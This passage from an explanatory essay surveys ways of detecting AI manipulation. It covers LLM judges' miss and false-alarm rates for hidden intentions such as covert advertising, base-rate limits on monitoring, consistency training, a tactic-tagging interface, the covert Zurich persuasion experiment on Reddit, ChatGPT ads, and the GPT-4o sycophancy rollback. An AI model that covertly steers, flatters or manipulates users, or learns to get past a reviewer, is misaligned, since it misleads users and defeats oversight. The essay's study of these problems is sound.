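The test set had 4,000 answers, about half of which contained a hidden intention. In one test, the judge's prompt described the category to look for. In another, the prompt asked only whether the answer contained any hidden intention. The table gives results for five of the judges. "Missed" is the share of manipulative answers that the judge passed, and "false alarms" is the share of clean answers that it flagged.

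| Judge | Missed, told the category | False alarms, told the category | Missed, not told | False alarms, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 11% | 27% | 10% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 15% | 8% | 40% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 66% |

The judges did fairly well when they were told what to look for. When they weren't, they differed mostly in how readily they flagged answers. Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all of the manipulation but also flagged two thirds of the clean answers, while o3 rarely flagged a clean answer but missed more than half of the manipulation.

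A real reviewer doesn't know the category of manipulation in advance but could work from a list. Srivastav and colleagues tried this by giving three judges all ten definitions at once, which made the judges more likely to flag answers. GPT-4.1 missed only 9% of the manipulation but flagged 29% of the clean answers, and o3 still missed a third of the manipulation.

Some categories were difficult even with a full description. GPT-4.1 missed 32% of covert advertising cases and o3 missed 64%, even when told to look for them, although both caught every case of invented consensus. The misses are discouraging because covert advertising is the category closest to what the shopping assistants did in the bookshop experiment. More reasoning didn't reliably help. The researchers found that the reasoning of one judge, Qwen QwQ-32B, frequently led it to treat manipulative answers as harmless.

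The hidden intentions in this test were also fairly obvious. Three people who knew the category definitions labelled a tenth of the answers, and their majority verdict matched the official label at least 87% of the time in every category. A message engineered to look neutral should be harder to catch. But some of the false alarms weren't mistakes, because an answer could contain a hidden intention other than the one it was labelled with. Excessive caution and insecure code have little to do with steering someone towards a choice, so the averages are only a rough guide to how well these judges would detect steering.

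A judge's accuracy also depends on what it can check. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), judges that had the source material found more manipulation in misaligned advisers than in an aligned one, while a judge without it found more in the aligned one.

### When most messages are honest

About half the answers in Srivastav and colleagues' test were manipulative. In ordinary use, the share of manipulative messages among those reviewed is probably far lower, so a flagged message would be much less likely to really be manipulative.

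When GPT-4.1 isn't given the category, it catches 80% of manipulative messages and flags 19% of clean ones. If 1% of 10,000 messages were manipulative, it would flag 80 of the 100 manipulative messages and 1,881 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 4% of the flagged messages (80 of 1,961) would be manipulative.

The share of flags that are correct is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the prevalence of manipulative messages, *d* is the share of them that the judge catches and *f* is the share of clean messages that it flags. With a prevalence of 50%, the same judge's flags would be correct 81% of the time. For half of them to be correct at a prevalence of 1%, *f* would have to fall from 19% to about 0.8%.

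Srivastav and colleagues conclude that more capable models don't solve the problem, partly because GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower overall score than GPT-4.1. But that score comes from the balanced test. At 1% prevalence, about 7% of GPT-5.4's flags would be correct, compared with 4% of GPT-4.1's, so a reviewer facing too many false alarms would prefer GPT-5.4. For o3, the figure would be 14%, but it would miss half the manipulation. These differences make a flag more useful, but flags from any of these models would still need further checks before anyone acted on them. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

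A judge like this can still be useful for screening. A person who read only the 1,961 flagged messages would do a fifth of the work and see 80 of the 100 manipulative ones. This helps only if the person can tell which ones are manipulative, and they may not be able to when a message looks neutral.

The 1% figure is also not a measured one. Srivastav and colleagues argue only that most of their categories are plausibly rare. If the hospital's system slants every note it writes, prevalence is 100% and there are no clean notes to cause false alarms. The only difficulty then is whether the judge can detect the slant.

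Rare manipulation is hard to detect even by pooling many messages. This judge would flag 19.6% of messages from a system that manipulates in 1% of them, and 19% of messages from an honest system. An auditor would need about 65,000 messages from each system to detect that difference reliably. The auditor would also have to assume that the judge raises false alarms equally often for both systems, but a slight difference in writing style could easily shift the false alarm rate by more than 0.6 percentage points.

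### Comparing messages instead of rating one

A reviewer who sees a single message has to decide what a neutral version would look like, which is easier with a second message for comparison. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask a model for the same thing about subjects on opposite sides of American politics, such as gun control and the right to own guns. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 gives a long list of harms when asked to criticize Christianity, but when asked to criticize Islam, it declines to attack the religion as a whole and offers a shorter critique of particular laws and movements. A reviewer might approve either answer alone, but would easily notice the difference when reading them together.

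The researchers measured this with two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, an LLM judge compares the two answers for differences in rhetoric and framing, using a list of 38 techniques. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rates how helpful each answer is. A good result requires both scores to be high, because a model can be even-handed but useless if it hedges everything, and a helpful model that argues whatever the user asks for can still be slanted in both directions.

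| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Qwen3-14B was trained on about 1,000 prompts. On half of them, a judge compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic, and gave the most reward to answers midway between the two. This reward was multiplied by a helpfulness score, so a balanced answer that said nothing received little reward. On the other half, the reward was for helpfulness alone. The trained model also improved from 82% to 98% on a separate test, with quite different prompts, of whether models help both political sides equally.

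These are large gains from a small amount of training. But the earlier booking experiment showed that training against a reviewer can teach a model to get past that reviewer. Phan and colleagues reduced this risk by training with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and testing with GPT-5.5. Still, the two judges may miss some of the same things, and the experiment had no human readers, so it doesn't show that the trained model sways people any less.

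If the evidence strongly supports one side of an issue, an honest writer will treat the two sides differently, and rewarding a model for taking a middle position would discourage that. Phan and colleagues say they target only contested framing and leave consensus positions alone. They also acknowledge that if the left- and right-leaning examples are lopsided, the trained model will learn a lopsided idea of balance.

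The hospital could use the same method by asking its system for notes on pairs of imaginary cases in which the figures for the operation and the tablets are swapped. An even-handed system would lead with the good news about each treatment equally often, so the comparison would expose a bias toward surgery without anyone having to decide whether a particular note is neutral. But the comparison is easier to set up when there are two well-known sides, as in politics or a choice between two treatments. If the system's aim were to make patients more dependent on its advice, it would be much less clear what to compare.

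### Showing readers the tactics

A reviewer who recognises a tactic could also point it out to the reader. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, which shares some authors with *The Hidden Puppet Master*, describes a chat interface that points out tactics during the conversation. In the experiment, 488 people in the United States asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk investments.

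For 238 of them, a notice after the chatbot's third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. A tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure it used as emotional, cognitive or social. Readers could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 people used the same chatbot without these additions.

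People without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people with it. People with the interface also rated the advice as more biased and trusted the chatbot's intentions less. But fewer than one in twenty of their messages challenged the chatbot's motives, and about 40% offered no resistance.

This is a much better result than researchers got from warning people about a biased writing assistant or labelling sponsored books. DISARM may have worked better partly because it explains particular phrases and the chatbot's possible aim, whereas a "Sponsored" label doesn't explain how the text is persuading the reader. But the experiment tested the notice, tags and explanations together, so it can't show which of them helped. Some participants may also have reported less change because they had just read in the researchers'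 own interface that the chatbot was manipulative.

The experiment also didn't include an honest chatbot whose messages were mistakenly tagged, so we can't tell whether readers learned to discount manipulation or discounted any tagged message. This matters in practice because a judge that flags 19% of clean messages would tag about one honest reply in five.

The tags in the experiment were reliable because the chatbot planned which tactic and which aim to use, if any, before writing each reply, and the interface took its tags from that plan. This method wouldn't work elsewhere, because a company that uses a chatbot to steer its customers would be unlikely to publish the chatbot's plans. The researchers had first tried to identify tactics and aims from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed with each other only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect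 agreement). A language model doing the same job barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11), so they gave up on that approach.

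## What deployed systems show, and what the law can test

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were being studied. They ran the experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta".

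### Sixteen drafts for a stranger on Reddit

The researchers described their method in an unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, language models received only the post. In the personalised treatment, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

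This system was real, unlike the hypothetical hospital system that also chose among 16 drafts. For each post, it wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked one in a knockout tournament. An account posing as a person then posted the winner, usually within the hour.

| Source of the reply | Share of replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
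| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, fine-tuned on past successes | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The comparison between AI and human replies has weaknesses. Human members chose which posts to answer, and the table compares their average reply with AI replies that were each the best of 16 drafts. Even so, the personalised replies outperformed about 99% of regular members. The researchers also commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were not later deleted. People may be more likely to delete a post when the discussion is unproductive. Assuming groups of similar size, if none of the dropped posts had produced a delta, the overall AI rate would have been between 6% and 7%, still more than twice the human rate.

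Random assignment makes comparisons among the three AI treatments sounder. Personalisation added 1.2 points, but with groups this small the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points worse to 9 points better. That range includes the tiny gains found in the large political experiments, as well as much bigger ones. The model trained to imitate successful comments did only about half as well as the generic models, so resembling persuasive comments did not guarantee that a comment would change minds.

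The experiment also had no control group of posts without AI comments. A poster who gave the AI a delta might have given one to a human who made the same argument an hour later. The results therefore show how often people credited the AI's comments with changing their minds, but not how often the comments made the difference.

### Who noticed

According to the draft, no member suggested that AI had written the comments. The moderators learned about the experiment only after it had ended, when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025. The moderators told members on 26 April.

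Reddit's automated spam filters did better. According to Administrata, they eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other people. The filters presumably reacted to how the accounts behaved rather than how they argued.

A researcher also read every comment before it was posted, to check that it wasn't harmful. One approved comment came from an account claiming to be a male survivor of statutory rape. The researcher knew this person didn't exist, but other readers couldn't tell from the text.

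None of this is evidence that AI can write text that steers readers while looking neutral. The comments on r/changemyview concealed who was arguing, but they could argue openly because direct replies there have to challenge the original post.

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. About 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma, and 65% appealed to personal experience. Compared with human comments from earlier studies, the AI comments relied much more on claims of authority and disagreed more often. But the human comments came from other threads, and the rule about challenging posts may explain some of the disagreement. The archive also doesn't record which treatment produced each comment, so it can't show whether the models invented more identities when they had a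 profile of the reader.

### The objections, and an unpublished result

The moderators objected that nobody had consented to being profiled or manipulated, and that the forum bans undisclosed AI. In their announcement, *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) also said that the ethics commission had approved "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without asking it again. In the profiling prompt, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported.

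The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that users go to the forum to ask for counterarguments. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but considered the risks minimal. Its ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice wasn't binding. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

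The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum. That method is far more ethical, but it can't measure whether an argument persuades the person it was written for, as the interesting part of the Zurich experiment did. Raters can only give their own judgment of an archived argument.

After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, so the reported results rest on a short anonymous draft written while the experiment was still running. The draft reports 1,061 posts, the archive has comments on 1,515 threads, and 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* put the total at more than 1,700 comments. There may be an innocent explanation, but outsiders can't reconcile the figures or rerun the analysis without the full data. The researchers also said the personalisation used only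 broad demographic traits, but The Decoder found that this account didn't fully match the plan they had registered in advance.

### Advertisements below the answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that the ads don't change ChatGPT's answers. It also promises to label the ads and keep them visually separate. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not accept money to influence an answer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. Anthropic's Claude has no ads, according to Stands' *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT*.

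According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), ChatGPT's advertisements are separate from its answers not only in layout but also in the services, models and code that produce them. One language model reads the conversation and nominates advertisements, an auction chooses among them and sets the price, and another model writes a neutral introduction to the winning one.

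OpenAI at first kept advertisements away from health and politics, but by August it allowed some for health and finance. It had changed its rules four times since March, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. In September, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which people can chat with after clicking an advertisement, in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A promise about ChatGPT's own answers doesn't obviously cover what a sponsored agent tells a customer.

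Outsiders can check some of this. AI Beat (2026) describes an analysis of the data that ChatGPT sends to a browser, which found that advertisements arrived as separate objects among the pieces of the answer. This supports OpenAI's account of how it delivers advertisements, but it can't show that the answer was written without regard to advertisers. OpenAI also reports that advertisements had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. That is even weaker evidence, because people in laboratory experiments often didn't notice advertising inside a chatbot's answers.

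A better check would be to ask the same shopping questions before and after a brand starts advertising, and see whether ChatGPT's recommendations of it increase more than those of similar brands that didn't advertise. If a brand's share of recommendations rose from 20% to 25%, about 1,100 independent answers from each period would usually be enough to detect the increase. The brand might have launched a better product at the same time, so an auditor would want to repeat the test with many brands. Comparing free accounts with paid ones that have no advertisements is simpler, but the two might use different models.

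Advertisers are getting better evidence than users. OpenAI is working with measurement firms on experiments that compare geographic areas to measure the effects of ads, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), and one of those firms has reported a statistically significant rise in purchases for a wellness brand. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* that outside firms are also piloting brand safety checks, which look at content, for a small group of advertisers. Neither the experiments nor the checks are designed to find out whether ChatGPT's answers steer the person who asked.

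### Two hospitals with the same notes

An auditor who found that a chatbot favoured an advertiser might still not know why. Camargo (2026) explains in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that an answer depends on the model's trained weights, but also on hidden instructions, retrieved documents, and any software that adjusts the model's word choices as it writes. These are difficult to tell apart from the outside, which Camargo calls the inference attribution problem.

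A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and software can adjust each probability by multiplying it by the ratio of the desired value to the original. Suppose a hospital's model would open half its notes with the survival figure, and someone wants 80% to open that way. The software multiplies the probability of that opening by 1.6 and the probability of the alternative by 0.4, which gives 80% and 20%. A second hospital's model, trained on old leaflets of which 80% put survival first, produces the same proportions without any adjustment. An auditor could read a million notes from each hospital and still not know which one had steered its patients on purpose.

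The proof concerns where in a system a slant comes from, not whether anyone intended it. A company can deliberately train a slant into the weights, and it can adjust word choices for innocent reasons, such as adding a watermark that identifies AI text.

The proof also assumes that the two systems behave identically, but an auditor who can change the conditions may be able to tell them apart. If the first hospital's notes changed the day after it stopped earning money from operations, old leaflets would be a poor explanation for the change.

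OpenAI has told reporters that advertisements "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Camargo considers this narrower than a promise that ads do not influence answers, because a company could leave the model alone and change its instructions instead. OpenAI also makes the broader promise, and Camargo presents no evidence that any major provider secretly steers its users.

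An experiment by Zac and Gal shows that ordinary advice and deliberate steering can have similar effects. They gave 265 people 15 euros each to spend on clothing from Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary search, and others used ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT told to steer them towards more expensive products. Chatbot users spent more than those who searched, but didn't buy better-rated products. The increase was largest with the steering chatbot, at over a euro on average. But chatbots also tended to recommend established brands, which often cost more.

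Comparison with the search group shows that these people were spending more than they otherwise would. Someone who had only the ordinary ChatGPT conversations and receipts couldn't have known this. Even with the comparison, they would need to see the chatbot's instructions to know whether someone had told it to upsell.

Camargo suggests that providers could run their systems on secure hardware that signs a record of the weights, the software and the rules for adjusting word choices. This would let an auditor confirm that the provider ran the system it declared. Somebody would still have to judge whether its rules were fair, and the signature wouldn't explain a slant in the weights.

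### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, that had picked up a slant in training. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed obviously bad ideas. OpenAI first changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, then began withdrawing the update about three days after its release.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Williams and colleagues had already shown with simulated users that training on such ratings can produce harmful behaviour that nobody asked for.

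The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

Better reading of the text might have prevented this, and so might measuring a more relevant effect. The user trial had a comparison group, but it measured whether real people liked the model, while the harm lay in what the model encouraged them to believe and do.

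Users caught the problem within days, unlike most people in the laboratory experiments. They could compare screenshots, and the flattery was often absurd. A subtler behavior that earned the same ratings might have lasted much longer. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI to explain the cause, because a deliberate attempt to make ChatGPT more engaging could have produced the same answers.

### What Article 5 requires

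Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, but a message isn't unlawful just because it steers someone. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

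The survival-first note would probably be lawful. Its figures are correct, and it would be hard to show that it appreciably impaired the patient's ability to decide. If the patient died in surgery, the harm would be plain, but a regulator would still need evidence that the patient would have chosen the tablets after reading a different note. The bookshop's strong persuasion looks more like a prohibited technique, but a slightly less suitable free novel would be hard to call a significant harm. Camargo adds that a slant could have a very small effect on each person but a large effect across a population, which is difficult to fit into a law that requires identifiable harm.

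The Act covers effects as well as objectives, and its preamble explains that nobody needs to have intended the harm, even though the word "purposefully" might seem to require proof that somebody meant to manipulate people. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 go further, saying the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, even if its provider didn't want this. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court could disagree.

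If the Commission is right, a regulator may not need to prove whether a hidden instruction or a training reward produced the wording. It would still have to show how the wording affected people's decisions, which usually requires comparing those people with others who read something else. A reviewer who has only the text can mainly help identify the technique.

### What developers test

The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks. The code of practice published in July 2025 to help them comply lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that signatories must always consider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but their own safety frameworks have treated manipulation quite differently.

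Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm at scale. Because the threshold concerns misuse, a model well below it might still slant everyday advice. DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro tested both the model's text, by counting cues, and its effects, by measuring whether people changed their minds.

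In its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four main risks. It removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, the same month as the GPT-4o update, and left it to usage policies and its rules for model behaviour. In some of OpenAI's earlier tests, people rated model-written replies to r/changemyview posts against human ones, so the tests assessed the text. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, in August 2025, included a test for sycophancy and an estimate that sycophantic answers in actual use had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, compared with GPT-4o. That estimate came from real conversations, but it was also based on the answers and not on what people did after reading them.

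Anthropic left persuasion out of its scaling policy in 2025 because it thought persuasion wasn't yet understood well enough. Its model reports still cover related behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, using automated audits. Like Microsoft's audits, these use a simulated user and an LLM judge. They can cover far more situations than an experiment with people, but they examine only text.

Developers could measure effects in deployment without deceiving anyone on Reddit. They already give randomly chosen users different versions of a model to find out which one people prefer. With users' consent, developers could use the same trials to ask people a few weeks later what they had decided and whether they regretted it. Outsiders would still depend on developers to publish the results.
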